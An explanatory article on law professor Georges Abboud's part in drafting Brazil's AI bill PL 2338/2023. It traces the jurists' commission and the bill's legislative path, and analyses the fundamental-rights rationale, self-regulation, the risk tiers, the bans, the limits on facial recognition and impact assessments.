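# Georges Abboud on fundamental rights and risk-based design in Brazil's AI bill

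## Who is Georges Abboud, and what part did he play in Brazil's AI bill?

Georges Abboud is a Brazilian lawyer and law professor who works on constitutional law and civil procedure. In 2022 he served on an 18-member commission of jurists that the president of Brazil's Senate appointed to draft a law on artificial intelligence. Their draft became PL 2338/2023 (*projeto de lei*, or bill). The Senate passed an amended version on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, which does not appear to have voted on it by early December 2026.

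The bill draws on two ideas, fundamental rights and risk-based design. In Brazilian law, fundamental rights are those guaranteed by the 1988 constitution, such as equality, due process, free expression and privacy. They apply even without a statute to implement them, and Congress cannot abolish the individual rights among them, even by amending the constitution. The protection of personal data became a fundamental right in February 2022, days before the Senate's president set up the commission.

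Risk-based regulation, the other idea, imposes stricter legal duties on uses of AI that could do more harm. The legislator sorts uses into tiers in advance, bans the worst, attaches extra duties to the dangerous ones and leaves the rest fairly free. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, takes this approach. The Brazilian bill combines the two ideas when it sorts systems by risk. A system's risk level depends on its assessed impact on human life and fundamental rights, the news site Brasil de Fato (2024) reported on the day of the Senate vote.

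### Abboud's career

Abboud earned his master's degree and doctorate at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo (PUC-SP), where he teaches civil procedure. He also teaches procedural and constitutional law at IDP, a law school and research institute in Brasília. His IDP staff profile, *Georges Abboud*, lists his doctoral field as diffuse and collective rights, the branch of Brazilian law that covers interests shared by whole groups, such as consumers. It also lists him as a founding member of the Brazilian Association of Procedural Law.

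FAPESP's *Georges Abboud*, a profile that São Paulo's research funding agency takes from his official CV, credits him with more than a dozen books, including a commentary on the constitution, a treatise on constitutional procedure in its sixth edition and a study of judicial activism. None of the titles it lists is about AI. He came to the subject as a specialist in how courts apply a constitution. He also sat on another commission of jurists, which the Chamber of Deputies set up to organize the legislation on constitutional procedure.

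Abboud also has more than a decade of experience in advocacy and consultancy in complex public and private litigation, and has worked as an expert witness in international cases, according to the FAPESP profile. He has published four volumes of *Pareceres*, formal legal opinions that jurists in Brazil commonly write for paying clients. Neither profile names his clients, so the profiles don't show whether any of them had a stake in AI rules.

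According to his FAPESP profile, Abboud is technical coordinator of the legal affairs council of FIESP, the federation of industries of the state of São Paulo. This tie needs disclosing because FIESP represents manufacturers, and an AI law would put duties on those that build or use the systems it covers. The profile gives no starting date for the post, so he may have taken it up after the commission finished, and there is no evidence that it influenced his work there.

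### How the commission worked

Three AI bills were before the Senate when Rodrigo Pacheco, then its president, created the commission on 17 February 2022 to prepare a *substitutivo*, a single text that would replace all three. RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, a reprinted opinion article, names their sponsors as Senator Styvenson Valentim for PL 5051/2019, Deputy Eduardo Bismarck for PL 21/2020 and Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo for PL 872/2021. The Chamber had already passed Bismarck's bill.

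Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, responsible for putting the text together. The other 16 members were Abboud, Ana Frazão, Bruno Bioni, Danilo Doneda, Fabrício da Mota Alves, Miriam Wimmer, Wederson Siqueira, Claudia Lima Marques, Juliano Maranhão, Thiago Sombra, Frederico Quadros D'Almeida, Victor Marcel Pinheiro, Estela Aranha, Clara Iglesias Keller, Mariana Valente and Filipe Medon. Some held public posts, including Wimmer at the national data protection authority and Pinheiro on the Senate's staff. The members were lawyers, and Maranhão told the others at the first meeting that they would also need computer scientists, engineers and social scientists, whom he expected to bring in through the public hearings.

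In his opening message, which Senator Eduardo Gomes read out on 30 March 2022, Pacheco asked, among other things, how new technologies affect citizenship and democracy, who is legally responsible when AI causes or mediates an event, and how to fight the discriminatory and racist potential of algorithms such as facial recognition, according to the Senate's minutes of the meeting (Senado Federal, *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). Cueva thought the Chamber had already settled whether to regulate AI by passing a bill. He called the commission's 120-day schedule very tight, and in July the Senate gave it another 120 days.

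Much of that time went on listening. Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), the minutes of the closing meeting, sets out the sequence:

- On 28 and 29 April and 12 and 13 May the commission held public hearings in twelve panels. They ran from the definition of AI, through risk, bias and transparency, to liability, supervision and codes of good practice.
- It took in 102 written submissions from companies, public bodies, academics, civil society groups and individuals.
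- After reviewing the hearings on 18 May, it split into five subgroups: concepts and principles; rights and governance rules; risk categories and algorithmic impact assessment (a documented study of what a system may do to people's rights, and of the measures against it); incentives for innovation; and supervision.
- On 9 and 10 June it held an international seminar, with one panel on democracy and fundamental rights and another on risk-based regulation.

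The commission finished its work on 6 December 2022 with a report of more than 900 pages and a draft law of just over 40 articles. Doneda, who had coordinated one of the subgroups, died before the meeting.

### What the record shows of Abboud's part

At that closing meeting, Cueva explained why the public record contains so little about members' individual views. He said members had argued "intensely" in their internal meetings and very little in the public ones, because nearly all the work went into the text. Marques said much the same. Abboud most likely did any pressing or resisting of his own in those internal meetings.

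Abboud did speak at the opening, where Cueva had asked everyone to keep to about three minutes. He said new technologies cause a "crise de estatalidade", a crisis of statehood, because the state's usual ways of regulating and deciding often fail against them. Abboud, a procedural lawyer, was also the first speaker that morning to say that the commission owed good work to the courts as well as to Congress, since a better text would help judges decide these disputes better.

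The speech contains no proposal and mentions neither fundamental rights nor risk tiers. Mendes made adherence to constitutional principles the first premise of any regulation and went through the rights at stake, from equality and due process to data protection. Cueva described the risk-based model then under discussion in the European Union, including its examples of subliminal manipulation and biometric identification. This evidence does not show that Abboud was the source of either the rights-based or the risk-based part of the bill's design, although he may well have argued for both in private.

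On 13 May 2022, Abboud chaired Panel 12, the last panel of the hearings, on impact assessments, codes of practice and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products under relaxed rules). A chair at such a hearing mainly gives the floor to invited speakers, so the role is weak evidence of his opinions. He did not coordinate a subgroup. He presumably worked in one or more of them, but the closing minutes list only the coordinators (Doneda, Wimmer, Keller, Bioni and Valente). He was not one of the seven members who spoke at the closing meeting.

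Abboud belonged to a commission that agreed on its text. Mendes and Marques both called the result unanimous, and the closing minutes record no dissent, so it is fair to suppose that he accepted the draft as a whole. He could still have had reservations about several of its parts. Frazão had predicted on the first day that members would agree about aims and disagree about how to reach them. Looking back, Alves described the draft as an average of the members' positions, and Sombra said its choices took a good deal of compromise among very different people. No article, proposal or objection in the draft can be traced to Abboud by name from these two meetings, so his own views have to come from what he has published or said under his name.

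### From the draft to the Senate vote

Pacheco introduced the commission's draft in 2023 as his own bill, PL 2338/2023. That August the Senate set up a temporary committee to examine it with the other AI bills. Senate records show that the committee elected Senator Carlos Viana as its chair on 17 August, and that Senator Eduardo Gomes, who had opened the commission's first meeting, became rapporteur.

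The bill that this committee approved differed from the jurists' draft. Senators filed nearly 200 amendments. The most disputed passages, Brasil de Fato reported on 5 December 2024, required AI systems to respect the integrity of information and combat disinformation. Gomes removed some passages, government and opposition struck a deal, and the committee approved the bill that day by symbolic vote, in which members do not register individual votes. The full Senate passed it five days later under an urgency procedure.

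The commission finished its work in December 2022, two years before the Senate voted, so Abboud, as a commission member, is not responsible for what senators added or cut afterwards.

### In the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies for review on 17 March 2025, under Article 65 of the constitution, according to the Senado Federal's official log, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. Under that article, the bill goes to the president for signature if the deputies pass it unchanged and returns to the Senate if they amend it.

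The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, responded by creating a special committee in April 2025. Its founding act, *Ato da Presidência* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025), provides for 33 full members and 33 substitutes, plus one more of each to rotate among the smaller parties. Deputy Luísa Canziani chairs the committee and Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro is rapporteur. Their work plan, *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025), scheduled hearings first, then Ribeiro's report, then debate and a committee vote. According to the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025), the committee held twelve hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, but Ribeiro's report stalled.

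In December 2025 the federal government proposed a companion bill to create the SIA, the national system for regulating and governing AI, which would supervise compliance. Under the constitution, only the president can propose laws that set up federal agencies, which is probably why the government did not leave the matter to the Senate text. In May 2026 the business newspaper Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) expected the two bills to come before the Chamber together.

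On 9 June 2026 Motta ruled out a vote that week, saying that Ribeiro had not finished his report, that other business was blocking the Chamber's agenda, and that he wanted to talk to the Senate first, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). The last reason follows from Article 65, because deputies who amend the bill without an understanding with senators risk having their changes undone. By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

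On 3 August the Social Communication Council, an advisory body of Congress, debated the bill, including whether AI companies should pay journalists and other producers for the content their tools use, according to Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026). Three weeks later, during the election campaign, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still described Ribeiro as the bill's rapporteur.

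The Chamber did pass a separate bill on competition in digital markets around the start of December 2026, and it is easy to confuse with PL 2338/2023. Motta welcomed its approval in Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais* on 3 December.

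## Why does Abboud rest AI regulation on fundamental rights?

At the commission's first meeting, Abboud based his case for regulating AI more on the state's ability to govern than on people's rights. He called new technologies the greatest challenge the state now faces and said it is often afraid to address the subject. According to the Senado Federal's minutes, he added that a large part of Brazilian society has often seen more of technology's harms than of the benefits that proper regulation could bring. He welcomed the commission as a response to the problem.

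An argument for fundamental rights fits this diagnosis well, because constitutional lawyers usually use rights to limit power that escapes control. Abboud's short statement does not make that argument, so several steps in the argument come from other members of the commission, experts who spoke to it and the wider literature.

### His writing on digital power

Abboud has published at least two book chapters on the subject. The first, "Os desafios da regulação na sociedade das redes" (The challenges of regulation in the network society), is a five-page piece in *Estado, regulação e transformação digital* by Coutinho, Copetti Neto and colleagues (2023). It appears in the book's section on regulation and the effectiveness of rights, alongside chapters on platforms and on liability for AI.

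The second is in *Constitucionalismo digital e direitos humanos* (2024), a collection on the internet, AI and neurotechnology that Abboud edited with Camila Pintarelli and Flávia Piovesan. He wrote the chapter, "Constitucionalismo digital ou digitalização do constitucionalismo analógico?" (Digital constitutionalism, or the digitization of analog constitutionalism?), with Matthäus Kroschinsky.

Digital constitutionalism is the view that constitutional limits on power should also apply to private power exercised through technology. The question in the title matters in practice because if the existing constitution already covers a social network or a credit bureau, legislators and courts need only apply it; otherwise, Brazil may need new rights or institutions. The title doesn't show which answer Abboud and Kroschinsky prefer.

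Neither the 2022 statement nor the chapter titles show where Abboud stands on risk tiers, bans, the right to an explanation, human review of automated decisions, impact assessments, liability or the EU AI Act, which was still a proposal in 2022. He may have discussed some of these in the chapters themselves or in the legal press.

### From the crisis of the state to constitutional rights

The argument that best connects Abboud's diagnosis to a rights-based law has five steps:

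1. AI systems exercise power over people, for example when they help decide who gets a loan or a job (reconstruction).
2. The state's traditional methods often fail to control new technologies (Abboud's own claim).
3. Fundamental rights limit power over people even when a company holds it (reconstruction, from digital constitutionalism).
4. Voluntary codes and market pressure don't enforce those limits reliably (reconstruction).
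5. The legislator must therefore turn the rights into binding duties (reconstruction), and doing this well will help the courts to decide disputes better (Abboud's own claim).

At the first meeting, Laura Schertel Mendes, the commission's rapporteur, gave examples of this power: AI was already helping to select job candidates, score borrowers, direct police patrols and manage court cases, and a facial recognition error could deprive someone of their liberty. Such systems are also opaque, so a person who loses out may not learn why. Another member, Clara Iglesias Keller, asked for ways to contest the use of AI systems, arguing that this protects people when rules are applied wrongly. Filipe Medon, also a member, cited the American legal scholar Jack Balkin's point that people's real relations are with the humans behind the machines. On this view, a right against an algorithm is a right against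 whoever built or deployed it.

Whether constitutional rights bind companies is more contentious. On the traditional view, these rights protect citizens from the state. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court went further in 2005, when it held that a composers' association could not expel a member without letting him defend himself. The association was private, but it had a privileged position in the system through which composers collect royalties. A dominant platform or a credit bureau that nobody can avoid seems to hold a similar position. But the ruling doesn't give every business the same duties as a government body, because an ordinary firm with many competitors lacks that position and companies have constitutional freedoms of their own.

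The commission heard a German version of the argument at its international seminar in June 2022. Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, a judge of Germany's Constitutional Court from 1999 to 2008, said through an interpreter that large companies such as Facebook and Google had taken over much of internet regulation. He also described the German court as moving towards applying fundamental rights to very powerful private actors (Senado Federal, *Ata da 7ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). He thought protecting individuals' data was not enough, because digital technology affects how whole areas of society work, including education.

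Scholars disagree about whether "digital constitutionalism" is a useful name for these ideas. Celeste (2021), in *Constitucionalismo digital*, finds the concept tempting but says that scholars have no single account of it. Pereira and Keller (2022) call it a "loose concept" in the English title of their article. Jane Reis Gonçalves Pereira and Keller wrote the article in the year Keller served on the commission with Abboud, so the commission's support for a rights-based law did not depend on its members sharing this theory. Yilma (2025), in *Reimaginando o constitucionalismo digital*, reports that some critics object to applying the old idea of constitutionalism to what they regard as mere regulation and self-regulation.

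These critics have a point about the name. A company can change its own charter of principles whenever it likes, which a constitution is supposed to prevent. But a rights-based AI law can be justified without the name, using only the narrower claim that some rights bind some private bodies. The Supreme Federal Court had accepted that claim long before 2022.

A more serious difficulty comes from Abboud's own starting point. In *O Estado e o Direito na regulação das plataformas*, Pedrosa builds on a doctoral thesis by the legal scholar Ricardo Campos, who argues that the nation-state has lost its role as the main force structuring society. If that is right, a national AI law may also fail, however well Congress drafts it. Abboud made the milder claim that traditional methods often fail, and he thought the commission could help mitigate the problem.

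### Why not leave it to ethics codes or the market?

By 2022 companies, governments and universities had published many statements of AI ethics. Carlos Affonso, of Rio de Janeiro's state university and the Institute for Technology and Society, told the commission on 13 May that after at least five years of such charters it was time to put them into practice. Marcela Mattiuzzo, who spoke for Ibrac, an institute for competition and consumer studies, said the codes are generally not binding, so their effect depends on how committed each company is. In the Senado Federal's transcript of the hearing, she adds that a regulator can strengthen the codes by announcing that it will consider compliance when deciding penalties.

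Market pressure has a different weakness, which is that the person an AI system harms is often not the customer who chose it. When a bank buys a credit model, for example, an applicant the model wrongly refuses has no say in the purchase. The bank loses some business through such errors, but it may accept the loss if the model saves money overall.

There was also a case for a lighter law. Deputy Eduardo Bismarck told the jurists that his bill set out principles and deliberately did not try to foresee everything. He wanted AI to bring Brazil patents, university research and wealth. James Görgen of the Ministry of Economy warned against deciding hastily on a technology still being developed, and Affonso himself observed that not every new technology needs a new law. These are good reasons to keep a statute flexible and leave harmless uses alone, but they are much weaker reasons to rely on voluntary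 codes for systems that can deprive people of a job or their liberty.

### Can industry write some of the rules?

Regulated self-regulation is a middle course. Industry writes the detailed rules, but the law sets the procedure and a public authority supervises. Unlike a voluntary code, this lets the authority step in when companies break the rules or write bad ones.

Paloma Mendes, a speaker on the morning of 13 May, described how this could work as part of "responsive regulation", which matches the state's response to a company's conduct. She pictured a pyramid with companies that meet their obligations at the bottom, where they manage risk largely through their own rules. Companies that repeatedly break the law move up and face heavier sanctions. She thought the middle would be the hardest to design, because there the regulator negotiates with companies, sends warnings and decides when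 to escalate.

The model uses what developers know, which makes sense if, as Abboud argues, the state's usual methods fail partly because officials know less than developers. Mattiuzzo made a similar point about impact assessments, which require a company to produce information that a public authority would struggle to obtain itself. She added that the assessments are costly, so they are worth doing only where the potential impact is large enough.

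A commitment to fundamental rights limits how much industry can decide. Keller warned at the first meeting that specialists advise against self-regulation where such rights are at stake, and that having a rule doesn't mean anyone complies with it. But she was open to hybrid arrangements that vary with the sector and the degree of risk. Miriam Wimmer, the member from the data protection authority, also wanted room for codes of conduct and joint regulation.

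Abboud's opening statement doesn't mention regulated self-regulation, so it is unclear how much of it he would accept. It is compatible with protecting fundamental rights if the law sets the minimum protection and the public authority can reject an industry's rules. A banking association could then write the tests for credit models, since its members know how such models fail. But it could not use the expense of testing to justify discrimination. A rejected applicant would also need somewhere outside the industry to complain.

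This model requires a capable supervisor, but if the state is too weak to regulate companies directly, as Abboud worries, it may also be too weak to supervise the rules they write for themselves. At the May hearing, Estela Aranha, another member of the commission, said that only ten sectors of the Brazilian economy had regulatory agencies, which leaves out most consumer transactions. Her colleague Frederico Quadros D'Almeida feared that a single-sector agency might put its sector's goals first. A health regulator, for instance, might tolerate too much intrusion on privacy for the sake of better medicine. Several speakers had proposed a council of different interest groups, but Keller pointed out that councils in Brazil's public administration traditionally advise and don't enforce.

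### Are rights too vague to guide engineers?

The most damaging objection to a rights-based law is that rights are too indeterminate to guide engineers or regulators. On this view, everyone agrees that AI should respect equality, but people disagree about how to build a system that does. Judges then make the real decisions late, case by case and without technical training.

A hypothetical credit model illustrates how serious the problem is. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B, apply for a loan, and more people in group B would fail to repay.

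| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would fail to repay | 200 | 400 |
| Refused by the model | 200 | 400 |
| Refused correctly | 150 | 300 |
| Refused wrongly | 50 | 100 |
| Share of reliable borrowers refused | 6.3% | 16.7% |

The model treats the groups equally by two reasonable measures. In each group, it refuses 75% of the people who would not repay, and 75% of its refusals are correct. But it also refuses 50 of the 800 reliable borrowers in group A and 100 of the 600 in group B, so a reliable borrower in group B is almost three times as likely to be refused. No engineer can equalize all three measures as long as the groups repay at different rates and the model makes mistakes. The constitution guarantees equality but doesn't specify which of these measures should count.

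Members of the commission had seen this problem in Brazilian legislation. At the June seminar, its chair, Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, said critics had good reason to fault the Chamber's bill for vague and ambiguous principles with no criteria for applying them to concrete cases. At the May hearing, Keller complained that people were using principles as a subterfuge to avoid regulation. Vague rights can therefore give companies too much freedom as well as give judges too much power.

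Fabrício da Mota Alves, another member, gave an example of decisions passing to the courts. The Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law, contains penalties but doesn't say clearly which public body should apply them, and he said the courts had concluded that they should apply the penalties themselves. He cited Domingos Farinho of the University of Lisbon, who argues that legislators should choose the enforcing body when they write the law, so that judges don't replace the regulator.

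Abboud's remark about helping the courts is only a partial reply. He evidently expected judges to settle many disputes and thought a good statute could guide them. But he did not say how detailed the statute should be, or how it would help an engineer who has to choose between measures of equality before any dispute arises.

Laura Schertel Mendes answered the objection more fully on 18 May 2022, when she summed up the public hearings. She accepted part of it, saying that principles can guide judges very well but don't always work as well for developers (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2022). She proposed turning fundamental rights into concrete obligations and procedures, and reported broad agreement on this across all twelve panels. She also cited the researcher Maria Cecília Oliveira, who had found that none of the three bills then before the Senate set out a procedure for assessing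 risk.

Such a law could require the bank to measure the credit model's errors in each group before launch, record which measure of equality it chose and explain why. A rejected applicant could then challenge that explanation. The engineer would know what to test, and a judge could review a documented decision instead of inventing a standard of fairness.

But such a procedure doesn't determine which measure is right. Someone still has to decide whether wrongly refusing reliable borrowers is worse than approving some who won't repay. Victor Marcel Pinheiro, the member from the Senate's staff, had warned at the first meeting against losing sight of the political side of such questions amid the technical detail. The reply therefore answers well the charge that rights give engineers no guidance, but only partly answers the charge that the real choices lie elsewhere. The procedure moves many of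 those choices from judges to legislators and regulators, which is an improvement because they can hear evidence from all sides and set one rule in advance.

Norberto Andrade, who works on AI policy at Meta, proposed testing draft rules on companies before they become law. Meta's Open Loop program had already tested a draft on risk assessment with ten AI companies in Europe. The draft paired a text written like a statute with a practical manual that listed relevant values, possible harms and ways to reduce them. Such trials could show whether engineers understand a rule and can follow it. They show less about whether the rule protects anyone, because the companies apply it themselves and Meta has an obvious interest in what the rules say.

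Rights make the wrongful refusal of a reliable borrower an injury that the bank has to justify, even if its model is accurate overall and profitable. A manual or a test can't create that obligation. If legality depended only on total costs and benefits, the bank could treat the same refusal as part of an acceptable error rate.

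## Which AI uses does the bill ban or restrict, and is the sorting sound?

The bill sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. General duties such as transparency and data security apply even to systems outside the top two tiers. In the Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), the commission of jurists reserved bans for cases where non-negotiable rights are at stake. Abboud's view of the tiers is not on record.

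The 2023 bill follows the jurists' draft almost word for word. The Senate text of December 2024 changes nearly every part of it. The Chamber has not adopted its own version, although its rapporteur wants to change the rules on facial recognition.

### Who decides how risky a system is?

Under Article 13 of the 2023 bill, suppliers must assess the risk level of every AI system before putting it on the market or into service. A supplier that concludes its system is not high risk must keep a record of the assessment. The supervisory authority can overrule the supplier and order a full impact assessment, and a fraudulent, incomplete or untrue assessment can lead to penalties.

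Companies therefore classify their own products, and they have a reason to prefer the lower tier. The record is the main check on this because it shows the authority what a company knew at the time.

The Senate text makes the assessment optional. Gomes, in *Complementação de Voto*, a supplementary opinion to the Senate committee in late 2024, called it a good practice rather than a legal obligation, but he also rejected an amendment to delete it because he considered it important for sorting systems by risk. If so, it is hard to see why companies should be free to skip it. A use on the high-risk list stays high risk even if the company does no assessment, but without a record the authority will probably discover many misclassified systems only after someone complains. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of Brazilian digital rights groups, wants the assessment to be mandatory again.

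The jurists had heard the opposite complaint on 13 May 2022, at Panel 12, which Abboud chaired. Ricardo Campos, of the University of Frankfurt and a Brazilian law firm, said preliminary assessments would burden start-ups. Estela Aranha, a member of the commission, answered that risk does not depend on who creates it. Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) records the exchange.

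Aranha has the better argument about which tier a system belongs in, because a three-person company's hiring filter can shut out as many applicants as a large company's. Campos has a point about cost, since a fixed expense is harder on a small firm, but that justifies simplifying small firms' paperwork, not excusing them from checking their systems. Article 32 of the 2023 bill already lets the authority set different requirements for small companies and start-ups. Coalizão Direitos na Rede also warns that large groups, which tend to buy such firms, could escape the duties by leaving high-risk products to small developers.

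The EU AI Act doesn't require an assessment of every system, but a provider who thinks a system in a listed high-risk area is harmless must document why before selling it. The Senate text is more lenient on this step.

### Which uses are banned?

Article 14 of the 2023 bill bans three uses:

- subliminal techniques that lead people to behave in ways harmful to their health or safety;
- exploiting the vulnerabilities of particular groups, such as children or people with disabilities, to the same effect;
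- "social scoring" by public bodies, which means giving people a universal score for their behaviour or personality and using it to decide their access to goods, services and public policies.

The last ban covers only scoring that is "illegitimate or disproportionate", so a court would have to decide which scoring meets that description. Under the jurists' draft, anyone who develops, supplies or uses a banned system faces at least a fine, and a company must also suspend some or all of its activities.

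Article 13 of the Senate text also bans autonomous weapons and systems that assess people's traits or past behaviour to predict whether they will commit a crime. The 2023 bill classed crime prediction as high risk but did not ban it. In May 2024, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) found a preliminary Senate version surprisingly permissive about autonomous weapons. The Senate strengthened these protections but weakened others.

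It also added a ban on systems that make it possible to produce or spread child sexual abuse material. Gomes says the ban applies whatever the developer intended. Read literally, it could cover any general image generator that a determined user can misuse. Unless the authority says which precautions are enough, the ban would reach far more products than senators probably had in mind.

The EU AI Act also bans harmful manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring and some crime prediction. Its ban on social scoring covers companies as well as public bodies. It prohibits three practices that the 2023 bill allows: building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images, recognizing emotions at work or in schools (except for medical or safety reasons), and using biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion. The 2023 bill requires only that people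 exposed to emotion recognition know about it. The EU act doesn't ban autonomous weapons, because it excludes military systems.

### Can the police use live facial recognition?

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of people the police are looking for. All three laws restrict it by default, but they differ in whom they restrict and which exceptions they allow.

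| | 2023 bill (Art. 15) | Senate text (Art. 13) | EU AI Act (Art. 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is restricted | Public security bodies | Anyone, in places open to the public | Law enforcement |
| Suspects | Crimes with a maximum sentence above two years | Crimes other than minor offences, if there is evidence against the suspect and no other means of proof | Listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
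| Victims and missing people | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed for missing people and victims of certain crimes |
| Imminent threats to life | No separate exception | Allowed | Allowed |
| Crimes in progress | Allowed | Allowed if the sentence can exceed two years | No separate exception |
| Fugitives and arrest warrants | No separate exception | Allowed | No separate exception |
| Separate law needed | Yes, federal | No | Yes, national |
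| Role of the courts | Must authorize the use | Must authorize use in investigations; police notify a judge about crimes in progress | A court or independent authority must approve in advance, except in emergencies |

The 2023 bill would have effectively imposed a moratorium by barring police from using the technology until Congress passed a specific law. The jurists said many contributors had warned them that the technology was highly dangerous. The Senate text removes the requirement for a specific law.

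The exception for arrest warrants probably matters most in practice. Some warrants are always outstanding, so police could use the exception to justify running cameras permanently. The judge who signs a warrant has approved the arrest, as supporters can point out, but has not considered whether the police should scan thousands of other people to carry it out.

A system with a very low error rate can still point police mostly to the wrong people. Suppose cameras at a station scan 100,000 people in a day, 50 of whom are wanted. If the system recognizes 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else, it finds 45 fugitives and flags about 100 innocent people, so more than two-thirds of its alerts are wrong.

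The timing of human review therefore matters. Under the 2023 bill, an official must review each match before taking any action against the person. A committee version of the exceptions, quoted in slides from the Senado Federal archive, still requires an official's review but omits the requirement that it come first. The review could then happen after an arrest, which would be too late for the 100 people in the example.

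Gomes rejected an amendment to delete the ban because, he said, remote identification makes errors, especially with groups that are already marginalized. Attackers can also fool the algorithms with manipulated images, according to slides for the Chamber's special committee in September 2025, published by Câmara dos Deputados. Brasil de Fato reported that André Fernandes, who directs a law and technology institute in Recife and belongs to the coalition, considers the technology especially dangerous in public security.

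The coalition says the exceptions leave the ban with little effect. This argument is persuasive for arrest warrants but less so for missing people, because a search for one named person ends when that person is found. Police still have to scan the crowd to find them, however.

For private companies, the Senate text is stricter than the other two. Its ban isn't limited to the police, and the same Senate slides list shopping centres and shops beside its wording. A shop that compared customers' faces with a list of suspected thieves would have trouble fitting any of the exceptions, which mostly describe police work. Neither the 2023 bill's restriction nor the European ban on live identification would stop the shop from doing this.

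In the Chamber, the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, wants looser rules for facial recognition in public spaces. Civil society groups oppose this in Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025), arguing that such use is unconstitutional and violates fundamental rights. A separate bill on facial recognition by public bodies and essential services has moved from the Chamber to the Senate, where Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2023) shows it awaiting its next step on 1 September 2026. That bill could supply the safeguards that the AI bill (PL 2338/2023) left to a specific law, but it could also override stricter limits in the AI bill, because a specific law usually prevails over a general one.

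### Which uses count as high risk?

Article 17 of the 2023 bill lists fourteen high-risk uses, including hiring and managing workers, admitting and monitoring students, credit scoring, access to essential services, emergency dispatch, medical care, self-driving vehicles, the courts, policing and border control. Most involve decisions that people can't easily avoid and that can do serious harm when they are wrong.

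The Senate narrowed the list. In education, Gomes limited it to systems that help decide student admissions or assess academic progress, excluding support and administrative tools. This is sensible because a timetable planner poses little danger to rights. The Senate also seems to have dropped the separate entry for credit scoring, which would be harder to defend. A lender's model could still count as controlling access to an essential private service, but the lender could dispute this, whereas the 2023 bill listed credit scoring explicitly.

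Coalizão Direitos na Rede asked the Senate in May 2024 to restore part of the original list. Brasil de Fato also reported criticism that many items had been removed from the list or changed from rules to good practices.

Gomes refused to exempt court systems that work under human supervision. He argued that supervision doesn't necessarily lower the risk, because people may rely too much on a system's output. The argument also applies outside the courts. If it is right, a company can't make a hiring system low risk just by having someone click "approve".

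A fixed list becomes outdated, so Article 18 of the 2023 bill lets the authority add new high-risk or excessive-risk uses. A use must meet at least one of nine criteria, such as irreversible harm, effects on a vulnerable group, or opacity that makes the system hard to supervise. Some criteria are very broad. For example, almost any system "could" negatively affect someone's use of a service. The main safeguard is that the authority must first consult the sector's regulator, hold a public consultation and hearing, and analyse the likely effects of the change.

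The Senate committee removed large-scale use as a criterion for high risk. Gomes reasoned that most AI systems use large volumes of data, so the criterion could make too many of them high risk. But the 2023 bill measured scale by the number of people affected, the geographical area, and the duration and frequency of use, not by the amount of training data. By those measures, a simple scoring formula used to judge millions of people could be larger in scale than a model trained on enormous amounts of data but used in a single clinic.

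Scale alone was still a poor test, because it would have covered harmless mass products such as spellcheckers. Senator Mara Gabrilli had proposed a better one, which would count large-scale use only where there was also a risk of harm. By dropping the criterion, the committee lost a useful indication of how many people one error could reach.

The committee added freedom of expression to the criteria. In remarks to Agência Brasil that Brasil de Fato republished, Fernandes said that cutting the passages on the integrity of information had weakened the text. Fernandes added that the cut might have little effect, because the principle remained among the law's foundations.

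The EU AI Act lists broadly similar high-risk uses in eight areas. It also counts AI safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, as high risk. The European Commission can add or remove uses under set conditions, whereas Article 18 of the 2023 bill refers only to identifying new ones.

Sorting by use works less well for general-purpose models, because the same model can draft a poem or rank job applicants. The 2023 bill requires suppliers to assess the purposes they indicate for these models, but customers may use them for other purposes. Gomes's version adds duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". This helps with the most powerful models, but when a company uses an ordinary one to rank applicants, the company is still best placed to know that the use is high-risk.

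### What does an algorithmic impact assessment involve?

Articles 22 to 26 of the 2023 bill require an algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems. The duty falls on both suppliers and operators, such as the developer of a hiring filter and the employer that uses it. The assessors must have technical, scientific and legal knowledge and be independent in their work. They may be employees, although the authority can require outside assessors in some cases.

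The assessment has four stages: preparation, understanding the risks, reducing them, and monitoring. For a hiring filter, the assessors would record the filter's benefits and foreseeable harms, how likely and serious those harms are, and how many applicants they could affect. They would also describe how the filter works, test it for discrimination, and justify any risk that remains. If the harm could be irreversible, they must consider even incomplete or speculative evidence.

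The work continues for as long as the system is in use, with periodic updates that include some public consultation. If a company later discovers an unexpected risk to people's rights, it must immediately inform the authority and the people affected.

The authority receives the assessment, and the public gets its conclusions, except for trade secrets. The published conclusions must include at least the system's purpose and context, the measures taken against its risks, the remaining risk, and any participation by affected groups. Article 43 provides for a public database of these documents. But the published conclusions don't have to include test results, so an applicant could read that the company had reduced the risk of discrimination without seeing the error rates behind the claim.

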